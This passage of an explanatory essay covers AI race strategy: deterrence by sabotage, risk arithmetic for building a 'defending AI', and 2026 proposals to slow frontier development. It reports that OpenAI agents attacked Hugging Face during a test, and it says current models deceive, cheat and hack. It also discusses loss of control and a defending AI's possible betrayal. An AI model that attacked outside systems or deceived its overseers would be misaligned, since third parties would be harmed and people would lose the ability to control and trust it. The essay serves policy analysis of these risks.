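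This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a government to build a defending AI in advance. Other countries couldn't tell a defending AI from one built to dominate them, particularly if both needed broadly the same abilities. The paper criticises a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites could see the site and China would not wait to find out what the system was for. Building the defending AI could cause a war, even if it never led to a hostile AI.

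Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person. If this sped up progress only tenfold overall, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They consider loss of control the most likely result of running such a process at full speed. They fear that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more to avoid falling behind a rival. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

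At r = 0.2, the calculation above would allow an 11 per cent chance that the defender is fatal. This is far more than Compton allowed because the calculation assumes an 18 per cent chance of disaster without the defender. Anyone who exaggerates the threat can use the same formula to justify a reckless project.

Deterrence also has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a government watching a data centre may not know whether the machines inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An attack based on a mistake could start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance what each step would mean, building data centres far from cities, and inspecting them, perhaps with AI that reports only whether a project follows the rules.

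Sabotage would also do little about accidents in projects that nobody considered a threat. No foreign government had an obvious reason to disable the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The threat of sabotage wouldn't deter terrorists either, so the paper also recommends that governments track advanced chips and keep terrorists from getting them. MAIM could delay superintelligence and discourage deliberate attempts to dominate the world, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

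### A slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

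Tools for checking what rivals are doing would take time to build. In Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorses the work and says the world may need to slow down at some point. Altman said on a podcast that society might need the time to "harden" against new AI abilities (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In the example, hardening would raise s, people's chance of surviving unaided.

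By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

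He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue to train new models throughout.

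In the example, the extra time would mainly raise a. Suppose r is 0.9 and a slowdown raises a from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of survival with a defender would rise from 13 to 26 per cent. Without one it would be 19 per cent, so building the defender would become worthwhile. But this works only if careless builders slow down too. In June, an Anthropic post quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) warned that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it only let the least cautious builders catch up. A smaller lead might halve a faithful defender's chance of winning, from 0.6 to 0.3, which would raise the a needed to justify building it from 0.30 to 0.51.

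Amodei wants to address this danger by keeping China behind. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might preserve the American lead, but they could also make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

Companies may not slow down even within one country. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Scientists restrained themselves at the Asilomar conference on DNA research in 1975, but they weren't competing for a dominant share of a huge market. President Trump has also rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

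In his November essay, Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training of models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer, though he doesn't say where the limits should be. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It describes these steps as experiments.

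Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop, whereas Anthropic's proposal is like slowing to about 85. If AI reaches a dangerous level after six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would delay it by only twelve weeks. That is far less than the year or two Amodei says he wants, though the law Amodei proposes would add a year or more over the same six generations.

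Barak wants aligned AIs to have a lead over unaligned ones, and would use it to stop the unaligned ones from ever becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, notes that this requires capping the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do so. Mowshowitz fears that most companies' plans would in practice end with AIs in charge, and the only better plan he knows is not to build superintelligence.

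On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argued for limiting how capable a superintelligence becomes compared with people, while continuing to build smarter AI. If every company kept to such a limit, a defending AI could be weaker too, and people could more easily survive its betrayal. If one company broke the limit, the others would have no defender of comparable power unless they had built one in secret or could build one in time.
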